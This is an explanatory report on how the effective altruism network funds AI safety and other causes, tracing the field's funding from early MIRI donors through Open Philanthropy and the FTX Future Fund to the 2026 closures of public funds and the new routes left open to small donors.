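# How effective altruism funds AI safety and other longtermist causes, and what small donors add

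## What is the effective altruism funding network, and who takes part in it?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of organisations that use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good for others. The name dates from 2012. According to Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?*, members of two groups coined it when they founded the Centre for Effective Altruism. The groups were Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. Some people act on the idea through their choice of job and others by donating. Effective giving means donating to the charities or funds that seem to do the most good per dollar, and encouraging others to do the same.

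Effective altruism is based on the claim that charities differ greatly in how much good they do. *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's website, says that some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others with the same resources. These figures come from advocates, and comparing different kinds of good always involves a value judgement. But even if the difference were only tenfold, choosing the better charity would still matter more than doubling the gift.

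Effective altruists use the term "cause areas" for the broad problems that donors choose between. Most of the money goes to global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risk, and a smaller amount goes to climate change. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide harm, for example from advanced AI, pandemics or nuclear war. An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. AI safety means technical, policy and field-building work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Many of its supporters are longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Donors who are not longtermists can also support AI safety because they expect dangerous AI soon enough to threaten people alive today.

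### What the money buys

The largest grant in the network's history went to global health. In May 2026 GiveWell, which researches health and development charities, approved $276 million for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), the grant funds 92 million insecticide-treated nets, which GiveWell expects to prevent about 67,000 deaths.

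Grants in other areas are smaller, and their results are harder to count. Good Ventures' *The Humane League* records a $10 million grant awarded in January 2025 to an animal welfare group that presses companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens and to improve the lives of chickens raised for meat. Good Ventures' *SecureBio* lists a $3.43 million grant in February 2025 for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a programme that sequences genetic material to give early warning of outbreaks.

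Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* entry gives the text of a September 2025 grant of $28,675,000 over three years to FAR.AI, a nonprofit AI safety research organisation. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes plans to use the year's funding to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, create a technical governance team, and pay for fellowships and more workshops. The announcement names five principal supporters, though the September grant appears to account for most of the total. Other grants are much smaller, such as the $77,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended for a six-month AI safety scholarship programme at the University of Buenos Aires.

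Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, contributed to all of these grants. Its money comes mainly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Even for the nets, which GiveWell researched and recommended, it provided $212 million of the $276 million (Coefficient Giving, 2026).

### How effective altruists compare causes

A funder needs a common measure to compare causes as different as malaria nets and AI research. The usual one has three parts. Importance (or scale) is how many individuals a problem affects and how badly. Neglectedness is how little money and effort the problem already receives. Tractability is how much progress further resources would bring. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* roughly multiplies the three, so a problem ten times as big, or ten times as neglected, offers ten times the impact if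 all else is equal.

The multiplication makes more sense once each factor has units:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The terms on the right stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness, and the middle quantities cancel. Lead poisoning illustrates the effect of neglectedness. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* puts philanthropic spending on lead at about $10–15 million a year before 2024, and spending on several diseases with a similar health burden at a hundred times more. An extra $1 million would have raised the lead budget by 7 to 10 percent, and one of the larger budgets by about a tenth of one percent. If equal percentage increases bring equal progress, a dollar spent on lead achieves about a hundred times as much.

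The test can mislead when people use it loosely. A neglected problem often stays serious, and its easiest solutions remain untried, because nobody works on it, so an enthusiast can count that one fact as evidence of importance, tractability and neglectedness. The result also depends on how broadly one defines the problem. Over the past decade, Coefficient Giving has come to give importance significantly more weight in the test, and tractability somewhat less, because it found tractability hard to predict a few years ahead.

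People who do the same calculation choose different causes because they put different numbers into it. The case for bednets rests on measured results. *Effective altruism in depth* puts the average cost of saving a child's life with bednets and similar measures at about $5,500, while governments of rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save one life. The case for farm animals also depends on the premise that their suffering matters a good deal. If it does, the cause is strikingly neglected. Nearly 10 billion land animals a year pass through American factory farms, and advocacy to end the practice receives $97 million, compared with about $5 billion for pet shelters.

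AI risk scores highest for someone who gives weight to future generations and takes forecasts of human-level AI seriously. According to the same introduction, a few thousand researchers work on keeping such systems aligned with human values, while hundreds of thousands or more work on making AI more powerful. No trial can show how much a given AI safety grant lowers the risk, but its backers accept weaker evidence because more is at stake. Coefficient Giving divides its money among several moral outlooks rather than trying to settle the matter.

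### Who takes part

*Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) counts more than 70 organisations in the network. Lucas Moore coordinates the network from Giving What We Can, and his figures come largely from the organisations' own survey responses. Most have fewer than five full-time staff, and only Coefficient Giving, GiveWell and Founders Pledge employ more than 50.

Roughly 86,000 people gave through these organisations in 2025, up from about 69,000 in 2024. Moore offers both numbers as orders of magnitude, because someone who gives through two groups may be counted twice and some groups reported nothing. Most of these people are presumably small donors, which here means individuals who give less than about $100,000 a year, usually through public platforms and funds. Large funders are the foundations, wealthy individuals and advised groups of donors that give millions.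 At nearly every organisation, a small share of donors gives a large share of the money.

Pledge organisations ask donors for a lasting promise. The best known is the 10% Pledge, which Giving What We Can began in 2009. Signers publicly commit to give at least 10% of their income to the organisations they believe can most effectively improve the lives of others. Giving What We Can calls the pledge a lifetime commitment, although its terms, set out in *The 🔸10% Pledge*, run until retirement. By August 2026, 11,153 people from 118 countries had signed it. Another 1,603 had taken a Trial Pledge, which lets them set their own percentage for between six months and five years.

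However, the number of pledges is a poor guide to how much people donate. Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) reports that the organisation can see the donations of only about 30% of its pledgers. It has weak evidence that a large proportion of the others are not meeting their pledge, and even weaker evidence that many give without recording it.

*Updates on the effective giving ecosystem (MCF 2025 memo)* (Moore and Hoeijmakers, 2025) sorts fundraising organisations by whom they approach and whether they ask for pledges or donations. Giving What We Can seeks pledges from the general public, and Founders Pledge seeks them from the wealthy. The Life You Can Save asks the public for donations, and Longview Philanthropy asks the wealthy. National groups do similar work within one country or language area. Effektiv Spenden covers Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and Doneer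 Effectief covers the Netherlands. Each took two giving seasons to reach $1 million a year.

These groups mostly rely on evaluators to assess charities or projects, and some evaluators also make grants. GiveWell is the largest in global health, with 79 researchers in mid-2026. For example, *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes how GiveWell's researchers compared nearby households on opposite sides of a provincial border, where only one side had recently received nets, and found lower child mortality on that side. Animal Charity Evaluators assesses animal charities.

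Few evaluators cover AI safety. Moore finds only nine public-facing organisations in the network with at least three staff on evaluation or grantmaking, and names Founders Pledge as the only impact-focused evaluator that covers AI risk. Several grantmakers also work on AI, but they choose projects for the money they control and need not publish a ranking for others to follow. Small donors therefore have much less published guidance on AI safety than on bed nets.

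One way around this is a pooled fund, which collects many people's donations and lets specialist managers choose the grants. For catastrophic risks, Giving What We Can relies on Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which now belongs to the Centre for Effective Altruism. In global health, GiveWell's Top Charities Fund works the same way.

Foundations hold the largest sums. Good Ventures supplies the money, and Coefficient Giving's staff investigate and recommend grants. Coefficient has begun to work with other donors in the same way. Klemin (2025), in the first newsletter under the new name, called Coefficient a "funder and advisor working with many donors." Smaller firms also advise rich donors. Jack Lewars's Ultra Philanthropy advises people who donate up to nine figures a year. Grantees, such as FAR.AI or the Against Malaria Foundation, spend the money on the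 work itself.

Many organisations fill more than one of these roles. GiveWell evaluates charities, raises donations and manages pooled funds, while Longview advises donors and runs its own fund. Organisations in the network measure their performance by "money moved", the donations they direct to recommended recipients. If a dollar passes through two organisations, both can report it.

### What a donation changes

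Effective altruists judge a gift against the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it. The Congo grant pays for 92 million nets, and dividing $276 million by that number gives a cost of $3 per net. GiveWell puts the cost at about $6 per additional net, because it estimates that the grant raises the number of nets reaching households by only 46 million. Without the grant, the Global Fund, an international body that has long been the main payer for nets in the country, would have spent about $115 million on buying and delivering nets. With the grant, it can spend that sum on delivery alone.

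The two funders can only estimate what would have happened without the grant. GiveWell estimated that roughly 16 of the country's 26 provinces would have gone without a net campaign, while Coefficient Giving put the number at 10 in its announcement. GiveWell also warns that a grant this large might lead other funders to cut their own commitments to the same recipient, which would offset part of the grant. Donors call this displacement, or funging.

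The value of each extra dollar also tends to fall as a project grows. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Malaria Consortium, a charity that sends medicine first to the regions with the most malaria and the worst shortages. As it raises more, it moves on to places with less malaria, where the same sum saves fewer lives. There are exceptions, since a second or third employee can make a tiny organisation far more productive, and a field with fewer than a hundred people may benefit from having more people in it. But 80,000 Hours expects diminishing returns to be the norm across a broad cause.

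A funder who accepts this should divide its money among causes rather than give it all to the best one. Oehlsen (2024), in an article on Open Philanthropy's approach to global health and wellbeing, describes the aim as equalising marginal returns, which means shifting money between areas until the last dollar in each does the same amount of good. GiveWell applies a related rule by setting a minimum standard for its grants. When it expected more money in 2026, it lowered that standard from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) estimates that this change may allow $90 million of grants it would otherwise have passed over.

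For this reason, Lewars (2026), in *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, objects to calling any charity "full". He argues that nearly every project can use more money, though less cost-effectively. He adds that donors to the Top Charities Fund, who supplied about $57.9 million of the nets grant, left GiveWell and Coefficient Giving with more to spend on other things. On that view, a person who gives $100 for nets may in effect be funding whatever comes next on a large funder's list.

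Coefficient Giving and GiveWell account for roughly 80% of the money moved. The rest comes from other large funders and from tens of thousands of people who give much smaller amounts. It is unclear what these small donors add if the large funders take the best opportunities first and can fill most of the gaps that small donors leave. Yet dozens of organisations exist to recruit them, and Coefficient Giving itself budgets about $7 million a year for effective giving groups.

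## How did AI safety funding pass from small donors to a few large ones?

In the 2000s, most AI safety funding went to one small charity, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It relied on gifts from individuals, but a few rich people gave most of the money. According to *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an outsider's study of the institute's tax filings, three people gave $323,000 in 2007, the bulk of that year's donations. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. The investigator had wrongly guessed that the institute depended on small gifts from enthusiasts.

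AI safety therefore had a few large donors almost from the start. What changed over the next 15 years was their size.

### What small gifts did for the Singularity Institute

At first, a few thousand dollars could pay for a lot of work. The institute told GiveWell (2011) that Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year and that some of its visiting fellows received room, board and $1,500 a month.

Small gifts also helped the institute meet a legal requirement. A US charity keeps its public charity status only if enough of its support comes from the public, and each donor's gifts count towards that test only up to 2% of the total. A charity with a single rich backer would have only 2% public support, when the minimum is 10% and the comfortable level is a third. Small gifts count in full, so each one allowed the institute to accept more from its major donors. At one point it was running short of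 public support and needed small donors for that reason alone.

The Singularity Institute raised much of its money in summer and winter drives, often with a promise that richer supporters would match each gift. Its 2011 year-end drive sought $100,000 but started slowly, as the title of *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (2011) shows. A year later, several major donors offered to match gifts up to a total of $115,000, according to *2012 Winter Fundraiser for the Singularity Institute* (2012).

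According to MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, gave it XRP tokens worth $525,000 between March 2013 and February 2014. Over the same period, Thiel gave $250,000 and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $100,000. Other individuals, and employers who matched their gifts, gave $690,000, about two-fifths of the total. Most of that presumably came from small donors. MIRI received no grants from institutions, because it had only just begun to apply for them.

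These donors came from a narrow group. MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given it more than $3,000 how they had first heard of it, and 21 of the about 35 who replied had read Yudkowsky's blog posts. MIRI found it very hard to win donors who had no earlier contact with effective altruism or with arguments about AI risk. But it was popular among effective altruists. In a survey of their 2013 giving, MIRI came fourth, behind three global health and poverty charities that GiveWell recommended. The median respondent gave $450 in total that year.

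Small donors probably had their greatest influence on AI safety in the summer of 2015. Soares (2015), then MIRI's director, told supporters what the institute would do at each level of funding. It would continue its current work and hire one to three more researchers with $250,000, grow to ten core researchers with $500,000, and build a second team to try a different approach with $6 million. The fundraiser brought in $631,957 from 263 donors, and MIRI grew from three core researchers to six that year. The average gift was about $2,400, though some were far larger.

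### Poker players and matching drives

Raising for Effective Giving found new donors among poker players. The poker professionals Liv Boeree, Igor Kurganov and Philipp Gruissem set it up in 2014 with the Effective Altruism Foundation and asked other players to pledge at least 2% of their income. They expected people who calculated odds for a living to be open to arguments about cost-effectiveness. Martin Jacobson, who won $10 million at the 2014 World Series of Poker, gave $250,000 through the group.

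Most of the charities the group supported worked on poverty or animal welfare, but it also supported MIRI. Malo (2016), in *2015 in review*, reported that at least $137,023 of MIRI's $1.58 million income in 2015 came through the group and its parent foundation. The total was probably closer to $200,000, because some players took the group's advice and gave to MIRI directly. This money helped replace Thiel's donations, which stopped the same year.

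Poker players also paid for matching drives. In December 2015 a player known as Ferruell matched gifts to MIRI up to an understood limit "in the tens of thousands", according to *MIRI's 2015 Winter Fundraiser* (2015). Two years later Dan Smith, Martin Crowley and Tom Crowley offered $1 million to match donations to ten organisations, and MIRI's supporters secured the full $300,000 available to it, according to *End-of-the-year matching challenge!* (2017), published by MIRI. Cryptocurrency was a bigger source that winter. By mid-December 137 donors had given $697,638, more than half of it in a single bitcoin gift worth $368,000.

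In a matching drive, a small donor can direct someone else's money as well as their own. MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) reports that Facebook offered $7 million to match gifts on one morning in November 2018, and donors used it up in 16 seconds. Eleven MIRI supporters had set alarms and got 20 donations through in time, worth $40,072. Another scheme heavily weighted the number of donors as well as the amount given, and MIRI won over 91% of that scheme's matching pool with just 64 qualifying donations. The whole fundraiser raised $951,817 from 348 donors, and matching supplied about 37% of it.

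However, matching money only benefits the charity if the matcher would not have given it anyway. Soares explained in his 2015 appeal that there was no matching because the large donors who would normally have funded it were giving to the drive directly. At least some of the earlier matches, then, probably added little.

### Musk and Open Philanthropy change the scale

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre on existential risk that Musk advised, announced that the Future of Life Institute would run the grants. The gift was more than six times MIRI's income that year.

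The new programme also changed who did the work by inviting university researchers to compete for grants, whereas MIRI was outside mainstream academia. Nearly 300 teams applied, and 37 won a total of about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Their projects included work on AI systems that learn human preferences by watching behaviour, systems that explain their decisions, and human control of autonomous weapons. MIRI also won a grant of $250,000 over three years.

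Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell's partnership with Good Ventures, paid $1,186,000 of the total, and Musk paid the rest. Musk had limited the round to $6 million, spread evenly over three years, and Open Philanthropy judged that this would force the panel to turn down good proposals. It thought some of the extra projects might have found money elsewhere, but it wanted the field's first formal competition to go well so that it would not discourage talented academics.

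Open Philanthropy then considered MIRI itself. Few small donors could judge work as abstract as MIRI's, so most had to rely on its staff's reputation. Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews from eight academics and four technical advisers, and a staff member spent about 100 hours on the research agenda. They were not impressed, and the reviewed work seemed comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year and gave $500,000 in 2016. It made the grant partly because it doubted its own assessment, and partly because MIRI had described the problem of aligning AI with human values long before most others.

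Open Philanthropy soon gave MIRI much more. In 2017 it awarded $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, 2017), and in 2019 it added $2.65 million over two years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, 2019). In 2020 it awarded another $7.7 million over two years. MIRI (2020) expected to receive $4.38 million a year from Open Philanthropy in 2020 and 2021, roughly 60% of its budget. That was more than four times what the 348 donors and their matching funds had brought in two winters earlier. After 2019, MIRI held no public fundraiser until 2025.

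In March 2017 Open Philanthropy made the largest early grant, committing $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory (Open Philanthropy, *OpenAI — General Support*, 2017). Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted this as more than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. The grant put Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, on OpenAI's board, with joint oversight of its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. A large funder could seek a kind of influence over an AI company that no number of separate $2,000 gifts would have bought.

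### Small donors hand over the choice

As the field grew, small donors found it harder to choose among its projects. In February 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism launched EA Funds, a set of pooled funds that let donors choose a cause instead of individual projects. One of them, the Long-Term Future Fund, covered AI safety. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, which announced the fund's closure in 2026, few others were making grants in the field in 2017.

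Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy, who had led its investigation of MIRI, was the first manager of the Long-Term Future Fund. Small donors could now rely on a professional grantmaker's judgement, but that judgement already guided the largest funder. A committee replaced Beckstead in 2018 and began making many small grants to individuals and new projects.

Effective altruists were also changing their advice about careers. The early movement had encouraged people to "earn to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate more. By 2015, 80,000 Hours thought that only a small proportion of its readers should earn to give in the long term, because many organisations found it harder to hire the right staff than to raise money.

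In July 2021, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruist causes, and that the amount had grown by around 37% a year since 2015. The movement was spending about $420 million a year, or roughly 1% of that total. The number of committed people had grown much more slowly. Todd and many others concluded that the movement lacked people who could start, run and assess projects more than it lacked money to pay for them.

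Most of the $46 billion belonged to Moskovitz and Tuna and to the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The figure was an estimate of how much of their wealth the owners meant to give away, with shares and other assets valued at 2021 prices. Little of the money was in a foundation's bank account.

If the estimate was right, a donor who gave a few thousand dollars a year was adding to money that the movement could not spend quickly enough. In another article later that year, Todd argued that small donations were still useful because they added to the same pool as the large donors' money, and the last grants from that pool still did a lot of good. But people with suitable skills now seemed able to contribute much more by working on the problem than by donating.

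### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022. Most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the chief executive of FTX, who had gone into finance to give away what he earned. Nick Beckstead left Open Philanthropy to run it, and William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, was an adviser. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and perhaps up to $1 billion, for AI safety, pandemic prevention and other work meant to improve the long-term future.

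It tried to solve the shortage of grantmakers by giving money out in several ways at once. Its staff picked some projects, an open call drew more than 1,700 applications, and dozens of outside specialists, known as regrantors, were given budgets to fund promising people they came across. By the end of June 2022 it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million. Staff choices accounted for about $73 million, regrantors for $31 million and the open call for $26 million.

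The amounts were unusually large for the field, and included $15 million for Longview Philanthropy, $5 million for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, and a $10 million investment in the vaccine company HelixNano. Many of the regrantors' awards were much smaller, and went to individuals who wanted to study, change career or test an idea. Small donors had often seen this as their niche, because they could find such people through friends and fund them before any foundation noticed. In 2022 a regrantor could do the same with a budget that few donors could match.

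The money lasted nine months. On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, held much of its wealth in a token that FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, but FTX could not repay them because it had passed billions of dollars of their money to Alameda. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

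Some grantees had hired staff or left jobs because the fund had promised them money, which it could no longer pay. Grantees that had already been paid did not know whether they could safely spend the money, and many small organisations could not afford a lawyer to find out. Under US law, a bankrupt company's estate can sue to recover certain payments made before the collapse, and gifts are especially vulnerable because the company received nothing in return.

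Several FTX grantees gave money back. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, decided to return its $1.25 million grant. Effective Ventures, then the parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism, settled with the FTX estate in late 2023 for about $26.8 million, all that its British and American charities had received from FTX in 2022. The estate also sought records from the Center for AI Safety about the $6.5 million it had received between May and September 2022.

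### An appeal to small donors

Other large funders could not easily replace the lost money. Open Philanthropy invited stranded grantees to apply to it, but it also paused most new longtermist commitments while it worked out how much more selective it had to be. Moskovitz's fortune, much of which came from Facebook (now Meta), had shrunk as the company's share price fell steeply in 2022. The $46 billion of the previous year had depended on his fortune and one other, which had vanished.

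Jaan Tallinn was still giving, and on a much larger scale than in MIRI's early days. His Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly supports work on AI risk, organised $33 million of grants in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). But the people running the small projects that regrantors had funded in 2022 now turned to the Long-Term Future Fund, which had too little money for them.

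In August 2023 EA Funds asked the public to donate to the Long-Term Future Fund and the Infrastructure Fund, which supports the movement's own organisations. Open Philanthropy offered to add $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million for each fund, so each fund needed $1.75 million from other donors to receive the full match. Open Philanthropy's employees also stepped down as chairs of the two funds to make the funds more independent of Open Philanthropy. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund published examples of grants they would make at different budgets, much as Soares had done in 2015.

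Within about a year, the effective altruism movement had gone from giving small donors little thought to including them in its plans. It wanted their money and a source of support that would not disappear if one person lost their fortune. But the appeal still relied on the largest funder, which set the terms, for most of the money.

Open Philanthropy was looking for more donors as well. Good Ventures had withdrawn from some areas in 2024, so grantees there needed other backers. In November 2025 Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, a name meant to suggest both cooperation and a multiplying effect. It reported directing more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice as much in 2025. It reorganised its work into funds that outside donors could join, while holders of shares in AI companies were becoming a new group of potential philanthropists.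 The funds were not open to small donors, as Manifund lists the entry point as more than $250,000 a year.

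## How does an individual's donation reach an AI safety project, and who decides where it goes?

A donor with $1,000 for AI safety can choose a project themselves or leave the choice to someone who knows the field better. If they leave it to others, often a giving platform picks a fund, the fund's managers pick projects, and sometimes those managers pass part of the money to other grantmakers. This arrangement partly broke down in 2026 because the two funds that Giving What We Can had relied on for catastrophic risks both closed.

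### Following $1,000 through the Risks and Resilience Fund

Giving What We Can runs pooled funds for whole cause areas, including the Risks and Resilience Fund for global catastrophic risks. Donors to this fund choose only the cause. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), donations that arrived before October 2026 go to the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund. Giving What We Can decided in 2023 to split the money equally between them, so each gets $500 of a $1,000 donation.

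Longview's staff decide how to spend the first $500. The Emerging Challenges Fund covers advanced AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons, and two of its four managers specialise in nuclear policy, so some of the money may go to work unrelated to AI. The fund will make its last grants in late 2026. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* promises donors a final report on them later that year.

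The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund still have to distribute the other $500. They had about $3.7 million left when they announced the fund's closure. They decided to spend three-quarters of it on existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mostly through a new platform called Lightcone Commons, and to give the rest to the fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund. If they divide the donor's $500 in the same way, $375 goes to existing applicants and other projects and $125 to the new fund, whose staff then choose which projects to support. By that point, the donor, Giving What We Can's researchers and two sets of fund managers have all helped decide where the money goes. The donor can read lists of grants afterwards but cannot trace the original $1,000, because each fund mixes it with other donors' money.

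If the same gift is made in October or later, most of it will stay in the Risks and Resilience Fund until a new set of evaluations finishes in early 2027. Normal quarterly payments resume from the second quarter, so part of an October donation could sit unspent for about six months. Some of the money may go out sooner. Giving What We Can is evaluating Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund and aimed to have results by December. If it decides to rely on that fund, it will probably send the fund a share of the money received in the last quarter of 2026, and a donor whose main concern is AI would then be paying partly for nuclear policy.

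Giving What We Can prefers this delay to making a less informed choice sooner. If none of the 2027 evaluations identifies a fund it can rely on, its researchers expect to choose recipients themselves after consulting experts. How much the delay matters depends on how urgent the work is. EA Funds, which runs the Transformative AI Fund, cites an argument by the writer Nan Ransohoff that the next 12 to 18 months will largely determine whether the field grows fast enough to use the money expected from AI wealth. If that is right, a six-month delay is significant. But EA Funds has an interest in the argument, because it is raising money for a fund that is open now.

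### How Giving What We Can evaluates evaluators

The wait results from how Giving What We Can makes recommendations. Its researchers study the organisations that assess charities, rather than the charities themselves, then decide which of those organisations to trust and follow their choices. Giving What We Can adopted this method so that it could cover many causes and serve donors with different values without becoming expert in every field.

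*Evaluation report* (Townsend, 2023) describes one such evaluation, of Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund. The researchers reviewed Longview's public material, internal procedures, list of advisers and some of the reasoning behind its grants. They saw nearly the full case for several of the fund's grants and a shorter version, written for donors, for the others. They also looked at six of Longview's grants or grant investigations outside the fund. For each grant, they checked whether Longview had clearly explained how the grant would reduce risk, considered possible harm, and asked what other funders would do.

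That last point mattered because Longview acknowledged that other funders would have paid for many of the fund's grants anyway, so the researchers had to judge Longview's grantmaking as a whole as well as the fund's own grants.

The researchers first planned to ask whether an evaluator reliably found the most cost-effective opportunities. Outside reviewers objected that no evaluator could meet that standard, so the researchers settled on the weaker test of whether they knew of a clearly better alternative. Longview and the Long-Term Future Fund both passed. Townsend found no clear reason to prefer either fund for a donor's next dollar, which led to the equal split. The split reflected an inability to tell which fund was better more than a finding that they were equally good.

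The study reports serious limits. The team spent an average of about ten researcher-days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence. It had little specialist knowledge of catastrophic risk, a field where experts often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm. It saw only one grant that Longview had considered thoroughly and turned down, so it could say little about how selective Longview was. Giving What We Can also had a conflict of interest. It had started the fund in 2022, asked Longview to choose the grants, and written the fund's communications until it handed them to Longview partway through the evaluation. Both organisations also belonged to the same legal entity.

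Even so, the result stood for almost three years. The 2025 round covered only global health, according to Giving What We Can's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025). *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) listed new evaluations of both catastrophic risk funds among the next priorities, but the funds closed before these could happen. In 2026 the researchers approached eight possible evaluators of catastrophic risk work, and only the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready to be evaluated. The Transformative AI Fund agreed to an evaluation in 2027, when it should have grants to examine.

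This shortage also affects other organisations. In 2023 Giving What We Can asked 16 fundraising organisations which additional evaluator they would consider following if Giving What We Can reviewed it favourably, and six named Longview. A gap in one small research team's work can therefore leave fundraisers in several countries with less to recommend.

### Why both public funds closed

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund closed it because they no longer wanted to run it. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's lead wrote that many other funders now made grants in technical research, policy and career changes, so the fund was less necessary than in 2017. The managers also had other work that seemed more valuable, and one of them, Oliver Habryka, was starting Lightcone Commons. The lead stressed that the other managers might not share all of these reasons.

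The lead also doubted that the field's greatest need was more hours of grantmaking. AI was changing fast, and the ability to notice neglected ideas and act on them seemed scarcer. In the lead's view, people who only assess applications rarely develop this ability because they spend too little time doing research or building organisations. The Long-Term Future Fund had been designed around part-time managers who also did such work, but small grants take a lot of administration, which suits full-time staff better.

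Finally, some of the grants that most excited the lead posed legal and reputational risks for the fund's parent charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism, because they went to individuals, companies or projects close to political advocacy. These grants took up a disproportionate amount of time, and the lead had begun to adjust choices to suit the Centre. The lead thought this tradeoff was reasonable for the Centre but did not want to keep making it.

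Longview Philanthropy explained that a public fund covering several causes needs sustained time and attention, and that it believed it was better at advising major donors. It reports that the fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025, an average of about $690 each. Longview offers its advisory service to people who give at least $1 million a year, so a single client gives at least two-thirds as much as all of those donors combined.

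Both decisions depended mainly on what skilled grantmakers wanted to do with their time. They were probably sensible for the people who made them, but within a few months small donors lost two of their main ways to fund work on AI risk.

### The Transformative AI Fund

EA Funds opened the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026, with Lowe Lundin as its full-time head. Lundin previously ran AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, which pools money from larger donors. Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, became an adviser. The new fund mainly supports technical safety research and AI governance, along with training and forecasting. It excludes biosecurity and nuclear weapons except where they overlap with AI, so it suits donors concerned only with AI better than the older funds did.

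The fund typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000 to individuals, new organisations and new projects. EA Funds argues that a lot of money will soon reach the field, but that too few organisations exist to spend it well. New organisations usually start with small sums, and a first grant of $25,000 can determine whether a pilot project goes ahead. Most of these grants will achieve little, but the fund expects a few great successes to justify the rest. This makes it a poor fit for donors who want a dependable result.

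The fund's staff choose every grant, but anyone can apply at any time. Larger foundations often start with an idea of what should exist and then look for someone to build it. Through open applications, a fund can find projects that no funder had thought of. The fund warns that it will respond slowly during its first few months.

Donors cannot yet judge how well the fund chooses its grants. It has promised quarterly reports with examples of grants and the reasons for them, and the first is due before the end of 2026. Manifund reported that none of the fund's grants had appeared in the public database on 1 November, although the database had no entries from any of the four EA Funds for that quarter. The fund's predecessor, the Long-Term Future Fund, listed its grants, but its last written account of them covered the period to March 2024.

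According to its *Transformative AI Fund* page, Giving What We Can accepts donations for the new fund but does not recommend it, because the 2023 evaluation concerned a different team. It does count in the fund's favour that the outgoing managers gave their successor about $1 million that they could have spent themselves.

### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons, which Habryka launched in July 2026, is a platform where several funders consider the same applications and share the cost of the projects they like. It is meant for people who give away at least $100,000 a year. New funders should also see a real chance of distributing at least $50,000 in the coming round (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). Small donors cannot take part directly, but some of their money arrives through the Long-Term Future Fund, which brought about $2 million to the first round.

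The platform adds a 5% fee to each grant, keeping 3% and paying 2% to the evaluators whose advice the funder followed. It waived the whole fee on the Long-Term Future Fund's money because Habryka and other managers of that fund were also evaluators. One reader welcomed the waiver but said it didn't address the bigger problem of bias. In such a small field, many applicants will be friends or former colleagues of the people assessing them.

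The first round closed to applications in August, with recommendations due around 23 October. By 1 November at least one recipient had announced a grant, but the platform had not published a list of grants. The platform expected the round to distribute about $45 million, well above the $15 million to $25 million that Habryka had predicted at the launch.

### The routes that remain open

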